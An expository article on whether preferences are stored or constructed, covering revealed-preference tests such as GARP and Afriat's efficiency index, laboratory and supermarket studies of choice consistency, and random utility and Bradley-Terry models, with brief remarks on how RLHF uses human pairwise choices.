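# Whether preferences are stable or constructed, and how choices are used to test it

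## What it means to have a preference before choosing

A preference is an evaluation that ranks one thing above another. Economists try to infer people's preferences from their purchases, psychologists from their choices in experiments, and AI developers from which of two chatbot answers people mark as better. All three need some account of what a person brings to the choice. One view is that people already have a ranking before they choose, and the choice reveals part of it. The rival view is that people often have no such ranking and construct one when asked, from whatever the situation brings to mind. The dispute is about fifty years old, and much of it depends on what "stable" and "constructed" mean.

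Suppose a shopper stops at the same supermarket shelf on two Fridays. The bottles and the prices have not changed. On the first Friday she buys a French wine and on the second a German one. Four explanations are available:

- Decision noise: she ranks the two bottles close together, and her pick varies from week to week although what she wants does not.
- A different context: something about the second Friday, such as the meal she had planned or the music in the shop, favoured the German bottle and would favour it again.
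- A preference shift: between the two Fridays she came to like German wine better, and she will go on liking it better.
- No settled preference: she had never ranked these two bottles, and on each Friday she found a reason at the shelf.

In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson describe a field experiment in which a supermarket played stereotypically French and German music on alternate days. Each country's wine sold better on the days its music played. The type of music accounted for almost a quarter of the variance in wine sales, and most customers denied that it had affected them. But these are sales for the whole shop, and different people shop on different days, so the figures cannot show that any one customer would have bought a different wine if the other music had been playing.

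Two purchases are too few to separate the four explanations. Over many Fridays, if the shopper's ranking is fixed and her choices vary only through noise, the French share of her purchases should stay roughly constant. A context effect should appear only when the context is present, while a preference shift should last. (Hunger that makes her buy extra bread counts as context, because its effect ends with her next meal.) If she has never ranked the bottles, the pattern is harder to predict. She might choose seemingly at random, follow the music, or keep buying German wine simply because she bought it once. So the consistency of her choices does not prove whether she has a ranking.

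### Orderings, utilities and menus

A ≽ B means that a person regards A as at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent between them if both hold. Her preferences form a preference ordering if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A holds, or both do, and transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C.

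The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates with a stamp collector. She prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap to a stamp she prefers. A dealer who finds her holding A can sell her C, then B, then A again, leaving her with the same stamp and thirty cents poorer. He can repeat this indefinitely. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for the next swap, however much she has already lost, but a real collector would presumably notice her losses.

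Completeness matters more for the present dispute, because people clearly have gaps in their rankings. Some gaps can be filled in only one way, because the person has not yet thought about the comparison and reflection would reveal her answer. Others could be filled in several ways, and nothing about the person determines which. A few may never be filled. The encyclopedia's example is someone who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If most gaps can be filled in only one way, asking people what they prefer is a way to discover their preferences. But when a gap could be filled in several ways, asking may itself create the preference, and a different question on a different day could have produced a different one.

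Utility, in the modern sense, is a numerical label for an ordering. A utility function u assigns numbers to options so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person strictly prefers A to B. If the shopper prefers French wine to German and German to none, the labels 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences, and so do 900, 5 and 4. Any relabelling that keeps the order carries the same information, and for a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity guarantee that suitable numbers exist. Earlier economists used the word to mean a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody had an accurate way to measure this and that social scientists should make do with the order. Someone who "maximises utility" in the modern sense simply takes the option that is highest in her ordering. Numbers that also express how much more she likes one option than another require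 further assumptions, usually about her choices between gambles.

A menu is the set of options available in one choice. When a person takes X from a menu that also contains Y, her choice is evidence that she considers X at least as good as Y. This is a revealed preference. It covers only the options on the menu, so buying wine from a shop that stocks no Portuguese wine does not show how she ranks Portuguese wine. A stated preference is one she reports in words or ratings without choosing anything. Economists have often distrusted such reports, but for some comparisons there is little other evidence. For instance, people prefer winning one lottery prize to winning another, but they cannot choose which prize they win.

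In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and base the theory of demand on choices, without relying on people's reports or on claims about their minds, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Historians disagree about how literally he meant it. Most economists adopted the technique but still thought of preferences as evaluations in people's heads, and Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes revealed preference as a broad framework that holds several very different theories. One of its later products is GARP, a test of whether purchases fit a single ordering. The psychological challenge began in 1971, when Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people chose one gamble over another and then put the higher price on the gamble they had turned down, a pattern called preference reversal. They repeated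 the experiment in a Las Vegas casino. More recently, AI developers have used human choices as training data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then tune the language model to score well on the reward model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that this procedure assumes that each annotator has a preference about the responses and that the task captures it. Psychologists had been challenging that assumption in other settings for decades.

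### Four things that "stable" can mean

The claim that preferences are stable can mean any of four things: that a person gives the same answer however the question is asked, ranks two options the same way whatever other options are available, keeps the same ranking over time, or keeps it despite attempts to influence her. Writers on both sides shift between these meanings, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

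Economists and psychologists call stability across ways of asking procedure invariance. It can fail even when preferences are stable over time. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* notes that some participants in the gambling experiments kept choosing one bet while pricing the other higher, so steadily that the experimenters could use them as money pumps, taking money from them through repeated trades. These participants were consistent from one round to the next, but they ranked the bets one way when choosing and the other way when pricing. Preferences that agree across methods but change over time are more familiar. A child ranks sweets above olives whether she chooses, rates or trades them, and thirty years later she ranks olives above sweets by all the same methods.

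For preferences to be stable across menus, a person who chooses X from a large menu must at least also choose X when some of the other options are removed. The Stanford encyclopedia gives the counterexample of Erna, a polite dinner guest. Offered the last apple in the basket or nothing, she takes nothing. Offered an apple, an orange or nothing, she takes the apple. If she does this at every dinner for forty years, and tells anyone who asks that she would, her behaviour is stable over time and agrees with her reports, but it is not stable across menus. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a visitor stays at a friend's house for a cup of tea, but leaves in a hurry on the next visit, when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the friend from the extra option.

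In both cases, an analyst can keep a fixed ordering by describing the options more finely. Erna ranks an apple above nothing and nothing above *the last* apple, and the visitor ranks tea with a harmless friend differently from tea with this one. That seems right here. But an analyst who may redescribe options without limit can fit an ordering to any set of choices, because no option would appear on two menus and so no two choices could conflict. Claims about stability across menus therefore have content only if someone has said in advance which differences between options count.

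Influence is the hardest to separate from the rest. A person might buy the same things for years because nothing disturbs her, then change after one conversation, so a long run of steady choices is weak evidence of how she would respond to pressure. Someone unmoved by advertising may still lose her taste for sugar as she ages. But a question can itself influence people. Weber and Johnson cite studies in which asking people whether they intended to buy a personal computer raised purchases by about a third several months later, and in which students who said before an election that they would vote did so at a higher rate than students who weren't asked. They add that people in such studies typically don't remember the earlier question. If effects of that size are common, a researcher who interviews someone twice to see whether her preference has lasted may have helped to preserve or change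 it.

### A stored ranking or a way of arriving at one

These four claims reflect a disagreement about what a person has in her head before she chooses. Slovic opens with a passage by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler that compares three possibilities. Values might exist as body temperature does, and people report them as best they can. People might know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Or asking people about their values might create them, as with the calls of a baseball umpire who says they "ain't nothing till I call them".

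Suppose a choice can depend on four things: what the person brings with her (her memories, tastes and goals), the menu, the way of asking, and everything else about the situation. On the stored-object account, what she brings includes a finished ordering. She looks up which item on the menu ranks highest, and neither the way of asking nor the rest of the situation makes any difference. On the process account, she brings materials and a way of working with them, and produces the ranking as she chooses. Slovic contrasts reading preferences off a "master list" with constructing them on the spot. He limits his claim about construction to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, so people could still have stored preferences for simple, familiar things such as breakfast cereals.

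Whether a preference is stored or produced by a process does not determine whether it is stable. A stored ranking can change, as the child's ranking of sweets and olives did. A process can stay the same while its results vary. A thermostat follows one rule all year but turns the heating on and off, and Erna's rule (take the fruit you like, unless it is the last piece) never changes although her choices do. A process can also give the same result every time. Few people have the product of 17 and 24 in memory, but everyone who works it out correctly gets 408. A preference could likewise be absent until someone asks, and yet be the same whenever anyone does.

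The word "constructed" is ambiguous in the same way. *Values and preferences* (2011), a review of the psychological literature, distinguishes two meanings. The first is that preferences change with context. The review argues that all preferences are constructed in this sense, because context affects nearly every part of choosing. The second is that people calculate their preferences while choosing. According to the review, many preferences are constructed in this sense, to a degree that depends on goals, mental limits and experience. The claim that preferences are constructed is nearly trivial in the first sense, and evidence that preferences change with context does not show that people calculate them while choosing. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), which takes the constructive side, argues that theories of construction are compatible with stable preferences, as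 one would expect if construction means calculation.

In Weber and Johnson's detailed version of the process account, a person choosing among three CDs silently searches her memory for what she likes about each, then for what she dislikes. If she is asked to reject one instead, she starts with what she dislikes. The order matters because recalling some things temporarily makes others harder to recall. Her memories are fairly durable, but her ranking of the CDs depends on which memories she recalls. This middle position is attractive because it explains why preferences are neither fixed nor invented from nothing each time.

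A process may also leave a stored ranking behind. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe a first-time parent who cannot tell whether a heavy pushchair is good (stable) or bad (awkward to steer), and an experienced parent who has owned a heavy one and now looks only at light ones. The first-time parent has to construct a preference, while the experienced parent more or less has one already. It is less clear how long a constructed ranking lasts. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* notes contradictory reports, with some constructed preferences lasting for years and others fading within minutes.

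Some economists would say that this question falls outside their field. For a behaviourist, as Dietrich and List (2012) use the term in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, a preference merely redescribes behaviour, so there is no further fact about whether the shopper had one before she reached the shelf. Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences are as real as electrons and other things that scientists infer without observing. Mentalists can point out that a choice such as where to study depends on what a person believes each option will lead to as well as on what she values, so the choice alone does not determine which preference she has. The philosopher Guala rejects both views and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and may have many different underlying causes. Just as sugar is soluble while it is still dry, the shopper can have a preference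 on Thursday night with nothing resembling a list in her head, and a full description of that preference may have to mention the music.

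## Testing whether purchases fit one fixed ordering

If a buyer with one fixed ordering takes one basket of food when she could have had another for less money, she should not later take the second basket when the first is cheaper. Economists have used this restriction to build an exact test that needs only a record of the prices she faced and what she bought. Each change in prices or in her budget gives her a new menu, so the test mainly checks whether her ordering is stable across menus.

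### From a pair of purchases to a chain

Suppose the buyer spends her money on apples and bread. On her first visit an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1, so the prices are (2,1), and she takes four apples and two loaves, or (4,2). On her second visit the prices are (1,2) and she takes (2,4). The test has three steps:

1. Compute the costs. Her first bundle cost 2×4 + 1×2 = 10. At the same prices, (2,4) would have cost 2×2 + 1×4 = 8. On the second visit she paid 10 for (2,4), and (4,2) would have cost 8.
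2. Draw the "revealed preferred" relation. An arrow runs from each bundle she bought to every other bundle in the record that would have cost no more at the time. The arrow is strict if the other bundle would have cost less. Here a strict arrow runs in each direction.
3. Look for cycles. The purchases fail if the arrows lead from some bundle back to itself and at least one arrow on the way is strict.

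This buyer fails the test. On the first visit she could have taken (2,4) and spent the remaining 2 on another apple. If she likes having more food, she must strictly prefer (4,2) to (2,4), but her second purchase implies the opposite.

Another buyer faces the same prices and buys (2,6), then (6,2). Each time, her bundle costs 10 and the other would have cost 14, which she couldn't afford. Her choices therefore produce no arrows, and she passes the test. Unlike the first buyer, who bought more of the expensive good each time, she buys more of the cheaper one.

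The weak axiom of revealed preference rules out contradictions between two bundles. If a person buys x when she could have afforded y, she must never buy y when x would have cost less. But choices can also form a cycle through three or more bundles, as the stamp collector's preferences do, even when no two of the bundles contradict each other. In the next example, a shopper buys two pieces each of two kinds of fruit on each of three days and spends 8 each day. The bundle she buys is in bold.

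| Prices of apples, pears, plums | Apples and plums | Apples and pears | Pears and plums |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3) | **8** | 6 | 10 |
| (3,1,2) | 10 | **8** | 6 |
| (2,3,1) | 6 | 10 | **8** |

A shopper picks apples and plums over apples and pears one day, apples and pears over pears and plums another day, and pears and plums over apples and plums on a third. Any two of these choices satisfy the weak axiom, but the three together form a cycle. The generalized axiom, GARP, rules out cycles of every length. Formally, x R y means the person bought x when y cost no more, and x P y means they bought x when y cost strictly less. GARP holds if no sequence of purchases has x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ and xₖ P x₁.

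A person who maximises a utility function that increases with every good must satisfy GARP, because otherwise the utilities around the cycle would give U(x₁) > U(x₁). The converse is less obvious. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function explains all of them, in the sense that nothing the person could have afforded had a higher utility than what she bought. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a proof that also shows how to construct the function. For each purchase t one looks for a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, roughly the value of extra money at that moment, such that for every other purchase s

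uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

For the buyer who took (2,6) and (6,2), the bracket is 14 − 10 = 4 both times, so u = 0 and λ = 1 work for both purchases. The utility of any bundle is then the lowest value of the right-hand side when that bundle replaces s. For a apples and b loaves, this is the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b, minus 10. Neither budget allows a utility above 0, and both of her purchases have a utility of 0. For the buyer who failed, both brackets are −2, so each of her two utility levels would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible.

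The smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b is one of many utility functions that fit the two purchases of the buyer who passes the test, and nothing suggests that she actually computes it. Afriat's theorem guarantees only that at least one such function exists. The requirement that utility increase with the goods is essential. Without it, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, a constant utility function would fit every possible record, because a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles could buy anything.

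### Near misses and lucky passes

A record either satisfies GARP or violates it, and most long records contain at least one violation. The usual measure of how badly a record fails is Afriat's cost-efficiency index. For a given number e between 0 and 1, an arrow runs from a purchase to another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most e times what the person spent. The arrow is strict if the bundle would have cost less than that. Lowering e removes arrows, and the index is the largest e at which no violation remains. In the apples-and-bread example, she spent 10 each time and turned down a bundle that cost 8. At e = 0.8 neither arrow is strict, so there is no violation, but at any higher e there is one. The index is therefore 0.8.

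An index of 0.8 means that some utility function ranks each of her purchases at least as high as anything costing less than 80 percent of what she spent on it. Economists often describe the remaining 20 percent as the most she could be wasting through inconsistency. There is no natural pass mark. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95, a threshold that Choi, Fisman and colleagues call purely subjective in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (2007).

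The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of a person's choices that together satisfy GARP. In the fruit example, dropping any one day breaks the cycle, so the index is two thirds, while the cost-efficiency index is 6/8, or 0.75. One expensive mistake in fifty choices may greatly lower the cost-efficiency index but lowers the Houtman-Maks index only to 0.98. Many tiny violations may greatly lower the Houtman-Maks index but barely change the cost-efficiency index.

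A high score means little if almost anyone would get one. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed comparing real people with an imaginary buyer who picks a point on each budget line at random, with every point equally likely. The test's power is the probability that this random buyer fails. With the two budgets in the apples-and-bread example, she fails only if she could also have afforded each of her bundles on the other visit. That is true of one third of each line, at the end with the most of whichever good is expensive on that visit, so she fails one time in nine. Passing on two purchases is therefore almost no evidence of a fixed ordering. The test has no power unless the budget lines cross, because a buyer who spends all her money cannot fail if one budget contains everything in the other.

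Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random buyers for each of three lengths of experiment. The table gives the percentage who did well by luck.

| Choices per person | No violations | Index above 0.95 | Index above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2 | 37.3 | 50.6 |
| 25 | 4.3 | 14.3 | 28.9 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Many earlier experiments collected about ten choices or fewer per person. Market data have a different weakness, since incomes and relative prices usually change in ways that seldom make a person's budget lines cross.

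### Budgets in the laboratory and at home

Choi and colleagues recruited 93 students and staff at Berkeley. Each participant saw 50 budget lines on a screen and picked a point on each to divide tokens between two accounts. The computer then chose one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted. Because the exchange rate between the accounts varied, tokens in the two accounts worked like apples and bread at changing prices. At the end, the computer picked one of the 50 rounds and paid the participant for it.

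The cost-efficiency index averaged 0.954, and 60 of 93 people scored above 0.95, according to the summary in Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), *Who Is (More) Rational?*. The random buyers averaged 0.60. People were consistent in very different ways: one participant nearly always put equal numbers of tokens in both accounts, which protects completely against bad luck, and another spent nearly equal amounts of money on each. Chance cannot explain scores this high over 50 choices, nor can the idea that people choose without regard to their earlier choices.

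Berkeley students are used to graphs, but the 2013 paper takes the experiment to a representative panel in the Netherlands, where 1,182 adults made 25 choices each at home on the internet. Their index averaged 0.881. Silverman's slides on the study (2015) put the median at 0.930 and the tenth percentile at 0.676, so at the tenth percentile a person's budgets would have to shrink by about a third before their choices fitted any ordering. In an early draft, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010) reported that 45.2 percent scored above 0.95, about three times the share of random buyers who do so with 25 choices. They also compared the participants with simulated people who had a utility function but made small random errors, and found that many of the violations were small enough that they could have come from such errors, or a "trembling hand".

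The published version, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), is best known for finding that people whose index is one standard deviation higher live in households with 15 to 19 percent more wealth. This difference hardly changes when the analysis controls for other possible explanations. Choi, Kariv and colleagues interpret the index as a measure of general decision-making ability. That is plausible, but then a low score may mean that someone is bad at acting on her preferences rather than that she has none.

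### What a rule of thumb can do

A pass shows that at least one ordering fits the choices, but it need not be one that anyone would defend or that the person has ever had in mind. Someone who puts every token in the left-hand account in every round scores a perfect 1, because her choices fit an ordering in which only that account matters. In the Dutch experiment the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so this often meant putting everything in the more expensive one for no reason. Twenty-nine people did this almost always.

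Choi and colleagues measured how common such oddities were by adding a mirror image of each person's choices to her record, with the accounts and their prices swapped. A person who cares only about her chances of winning money should be content with the swapped choices too. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Some drop was likely, because a longer record has more room for cycles and can never score higher than the original, but a drop this large suggests that many of the orderings that fit the original choices were strange.

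Always splitting the tokens equally also earns a perfect score. It is the right policy for someone who cannot bear any risk, but people may also choose it to avoid thinking about exchange rates. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may use a simple rule to cope with a complex task, and that their choices may then reveal an ordering that differs from their true one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, found signs that people carry such rules between tasks. Their participants divided tokens between two risky accounts and, in another task, between themselves and a stranger. When the two prices were similar, about a quarter of people in each task consistently chose near the middle. Of those who did so in the risk task, 45 percent also did so in the sharing task, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Chen and colleagues think it more likely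 that people used the same rule on two similar-looking screens than that caution and fairness go together.

A ranking that someone constructs on the spot can therefore pass the test, just as one she has had for years can, provided she constructs it the same way each time. The same is true of what psychologists call coherent arbitrariness, in which an irrelevant number affects how highly people value things but their later answers are consistent with one another. Since the screen and the type of question stay the same throughout these experiments, a high score is not evidence of procedure invariance. The participants who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other could have passed a GARP test made up only of choices.

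### What a failure can mean

A failed test is just as open to interpretation. Choi and colleagues list three kinds of cause. People may miscalculate or click in the wrong place. They may simplify a hard problem, or respond to how it looks, in ways that are inconsistent from one round to the next. Or each choice may maximise a utility function that depends on something unrecorded, such as a reference point that moves, so a person could know exactly what she wants every time and still fail. A cycle in the recorded choices shows only that no single increasing utility function over the recorded goods fits them all.

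With three goods, researchers can narrow down the possible explanations for a violation of GARP. When there are only two goods, every violation of GARP contains a violation of the weak axiom, but with three, a longer cycle can appear without one, as in the fruit example. The weak axiom follows from completeness alone, so a person who can compare any two bundles but whose preferences run in circles will satisfy the weak axiom and violate GARP. Violations of the weak axiom need some other explanation, such as gaps in the ranking.

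Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, used this index with 168 students at two Californian universities, who each divided tokens among three equally likely accounts on 50 budgets. Only 27 never violated GARP, though 63 percent scored above 0.95. The other 141 all violated the weak axiom too. For all but four participants, the budget cut that removed the violations of the weak axiom also removed the longer cycles. This is strong evidence against theories in which people have complete but circular preferences about risk. It is weaker evidence that their preferences are incomplete, because clicking slightly off target on two budgets also produces a contradiction between two bundles. Dembo and colleagues treat the index as a measure of error.

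They also calculated how well the choices fitted an ordering that always ranks better chances of more money above worse ones. Nobody's choices fitted such an ordering perfectly, and only 28 percent of people scored above 0.95, compared with 63 percent when any ordering was allowed. In the Netherlands, too, people's choices fitted much less well under this restriction.

### Unreliable scores and unstable preferences

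If the index measures a lasting trait, people who take the test twice should get similar scores both times, relative to other people. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, checked this in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants, including both experiments by Choi and colleagues. They used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. By the usual standards, a value below 0.5 is poor and one between 0.5 and 0.75 is moderate.

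In Nitsch and colleagues' main experiment, 148 people divided imaginary money between themselves and their best friend. They made 40 choices in each of three screen layouts, then repeated them all. The cost-efficiency index had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.52 between the two rounds, depending on the layout, and about 0.4 between layouts. Five months later, 97 of the participants came back, and the correlation over that gap was 0.51, no worse than over a few minutes. For the other datasets, Nitsch and colleagues mostly compared one half of a person's choices with the other half, which gave correlations of 0.26 for the Berkeley experiment and 0.50 for the Dutch one. The Houtman-Maks index was no more reliable overall, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.69.

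This result does not show that people's preferences are unstable. Suppose that one person scores 0.97 and another 0.98, and the next day they swap places. The index is a poor way to distinguish them, yet both came close to satisfying GARP on both days. Nitsch and colleagues think that something like this is the main reason for their result. Most participants were highly consistent, so their scores differed little. Predicting that a person would get the average score was about twice as accurate as predicting that she would repeat her own. Letting people revise some of their choices did not make the index more reliable, which is evidence against careless mistakes as the cause. Small differences between people are a less convincing explanation for the Dutch data, where scores varied widely. Half a record there is also only about twelve choices, so measurement error probably mattered more.

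Scoring each day separately can also miss a change in a participant's ordering. A participant could split her tokens equally in every round on Monday and put everything in the cheaper account in every round on Tuesday. She would score a perfect 1 on both days, so her score would look perfectly reliable even though she had followed two different orderings. To detect the change, a researcher would have to test both days' choices together.

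### From the experiment to the supermarket

The experiments last about an hour and use tokens. Chen and colleagues compared experimental choices with real purchases for 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Each customer made 22 choices between risky accounts, and the chain's records showed their meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months. The average index was nearly the same in both, at 0.941 for the experiment and 0.946 for the supermarket purchases. But a customer's score in one did not predict their score in the other, whichever index the researchers used.

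One reason could be that preferences about risk differ from preferences about food. In a second experiment, 302 other customers made choices about risk, about sharing money with a stranger, and about ham and tomatoes. The correlations between their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41, so the type of good makes some difference, but customers who scored higher on one task tended to score higher on the others, which used a similar screen. Scores based on supermarket purchases were only weakly related, with correlations from about −0.05 to 0.17 between pairs of food categories and from 0.11 to 0.19 between pairs of years.

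Supermarket records are also harder to interpret. The "price of meat" for each customer is the average price of the meat she bought that month, so it goes up when she switches from mince to steak. The results stayed much the same when Chen and colleagues used the same prices for all customers, and when they looked only at pork and leafy vegetables. They also compared each person's index with the score she would have got if her own spending shares had come in a random order. By this test, 77 percent of the customers were approximately maximising some utility function in the experiment, but only 23 percent were in the supermarket. They conclude that the supermarket choices were more random, which may be true. But shuffling makes little difference to the score of someone who always spends about the same share of her food money on meat, and one of the simplest utility functions predicts a steady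 share.

The same records can be used to test whether what people want has changed. Chen and colleagues computed the index for a customer's spring purchases, for her autumn purchases, and for both together. If each season's purchases fit some ordering well but the combined purchases fit none, something about her choices has changed. Because a longer record is more likely to contain violations anyway, they compared the drop in the index from combining the seasons with the drop from combining random divisions of the same purchases. Spring differed detectably from autumn and winter, meal times from other hours, and discounted purchases from full-price ones. The differences were small. Combining spring and autumn lowered the index by 0.012, compared with 0.009 for a random division. A separate estimate suggested that customers favoured vegetables more in spring, when most vegetables are freshest.

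Seasons recur, so this is better evidence that context affects choices than that preferences shifted. If the record distinguished spring vegetables from winter ones, the same customers' purchases might fit one ordering more closely. The researchers detected no significant difference between 2019 and 2020. Economists have applied similar tests to household panels to look for lasting changes in taste.

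## Inferring preferences from choices that vary

A GARP test treats every purchase as the best one available under a single fixed preference ordering. But people often change their answer when an experimenter repeats a question exactly. In Agranov and Ortoleva's *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015), 90 percent of participants chose different lotteries when the same question came up again later in the session. Under a fixed ordering, someone who picks A over B and later B over A must be indifferent between them, which would make nearly everyone indifferent about something. Economists usually assume instead that utility varies from one choice to the next, and they use the frequency of each choice to estimate the underlying preferences.

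### From frequencies to utilities

In the simplest random utility model, each option has a fixed utility u, and chance adds an error ε to it every time the person chooses. She picks A over B when u(A) + ε(A) > u(B) + ε(B). The wider the gap between the two utilities, the less often the errors reverse it. To turn a frequency into a gap, an analyst has to assume something about how the errors are distributed, and the most popular assumption gives the logit formula:

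P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))]

The odds of A against B are then exp(u(A) − u(B)), so the utility gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If she chooses A 75 percent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. The Bradley-Terry model is the same formula written in terms of each option's strength, w = exp(u). Here the strengths are 3 for A and 1 for B, so the probability of A is 3/(3 + 1). AI developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model to train reward models.

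The figure of 1.10 measures the gap relative to the size of the errors. Someone who prefers A just as strongly but makes errors twice as large would have an estimated gap of 0.55 and choose A 63 percent of the time. A small estimated gap may therefore mean that a person has a weak preference or that she makes large errors.

The formula also predicts choices between new pairs. If she chooses B over C 75 percent of the time too, the odds multiply, and she should choose A over C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the time. Errors that follow a bell curve would give 91 percent, so the exact shape hardly matters here. It matters more when errors are lopsided. A person could then choose A 75 percent of the time although B has the higher average utility, if B is much better the other 25 percent of the time. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) prove that choice frequencies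 reveal no preference unless the analyst makes assumptions about how the errors are distributed.

In one example, a person chooses between 1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of winning 20. Her utility from an amount m is m^α, where α reflects her attitude to risk and takes a random value between 0.4 and 1.4 each time she chooses. She takes the certain payment whenever α is below 1, which happens 60 percent of the time, but the lottery's utility is 0.05 higher on average. An analyst who assumed symmetric errors would wrongly conclude that she prefers the certain payment.

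It is debatable whether she has such a preference, though. The example sets the utility of receiving 1 to 1 on every draw. We could equally well set the utility of receiving 20 to 1. Every choice would stay the same, but the certain payment would then have the higher average utility, by about 0.05. So if her attitude to risk really does change from one choice to the next, which option she prefers "on average" depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

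### One person or many

Suppose 75 percent of a shop's customers choose A and 25 percent choose B. Three quarters of them may always want A and the rest always want B, or every customer may have the same 75 percent chance of choosing A on each visit. One round of data cannot distinguish these cases, and the logit formula gives a utility gap of 1.10 between A and B in both. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye, 2018) allows both readings of random utility: one person's assessments may fluctuate, or people may differ in ways the data do not record.

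A second round of choices distinguishes the two cases. If every customer has a fixed preference, nobody switches. If every customer chooses at random each time, with a 75 percent chance of picking A, then 0.75 × 0.25 of them switch from A to B and 0.25 × 0.75 switch from B to A, for a total of 37.5 percent. If the shopkeeper stocked only A, she would disappoint the same quarter of her customers every time in the first case, and each customer on a quarter of visits in the second.

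Real populations are probably somewhere in between. If half the customers always want A and the other half choose at random, A still gets 75 percent and 25 percent of customers switch. The calculation also assumes that a customer's two choices are independent. A customer who buys the same thing again out of habit looks exactly like one with a fixed preference.

### Testing random utility without a formula

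Random utility has consequences that hold for any distribution of errors or tastes, provided that the distribution does not depend on the menu. The best known is regularity: adding an option to a menu cannot raise the probability of choosing one already there. If 30 percent of customers choose tea when a café offers tea and coffee, at most 30 percent can choose tea once it also offers juice, because anyone who ranks tea first among the three must also rank it above coffee. (Experimenters have produced violations with decoys, extra options that make one of the others look better.)

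Regularity has no bearing on data that consist only of pairs, but another restriction does. Take the three statements "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x". Any one ordering agrees with at most two of them, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, describe two people who show how little this establishes about stability:

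- One person draws a new ordering for each choice, with equal chances of x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. She chooses x over y, y over z and z over x two thirds of the time each. The probabilities add up to exactly 2, so she passes.
- Another always ranks x above y above z but makes mistakes, 5 percent of the time when comparing x with y or y with z and 25 percent of the time when comparing x with z. Her probabilities are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25, which add up to 2.15, so she fails.

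The person who fails the test has the more stable preferences. She fails because her error rate depends on which pair of options she is comparing, whereas a standard random utility model assigns errors to individual options.

Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found the general test. The analyst lists every possible ordering and writes down what a person with that ordering would choose from each menu. The data pass if the same mix of these imaginary people can reproduce the observed choice frequencies for every menu. Budgets involve infinitely many bundles, but Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, made the test practical by tracking only where a bundle lies relative to the other budget lines.

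In the GARP example with apples and bread, one third of each visit's budget line lies inside the other visit's budget. A shopper with a fixed ordering can buy from that third on one visit but not on both. If 70 percent of shoppers buy from it at the first prices and 60 percent at the second, at least 30 percent must have done both, which contradicts random utility. Figures of 40 and 50 percent would be consistent with it.

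Applying the test to households takes further work, because McFadden and Richter assumed that the analyst knows the true frequencies and that everyone facing the same prices spends the same amount (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, *Revealed Price Preference*, 2018). Kitamura and Stoye allowed for sampling error and estimated what people would have bought at the median level of spending. Random utility has done reasonably well on such data, but the test is easy to pass. In the example with 40 and 50 percent, the same 40 percent of shoppers might have contradicted themselves, and separate surveys would not reveal it. Kashaev and Aguiar (2022), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models*, show that following the same people over time can reveal inconsistencies that separate surveys miss. Even then, if a person's utility may change freely between purchases, no record of that person's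 purchases alone can fail the test.

### Error, mixing or uncertainty

One person's answers may vary for at least three reasons. She may have a fixed preference and make errors. She may want a mixture, for instance to hedge or to avoid regretting a single choice. Or she may be uncertain which option she prefers, perhaps because she has no ranking of the two. If she makes errors, the best way to satisfy her is to give her what she chooses most often. If she wants a mixture, she would rather have that than always get her most frequent choice. If she is uncertain, her choices may not show what would satisfy her.

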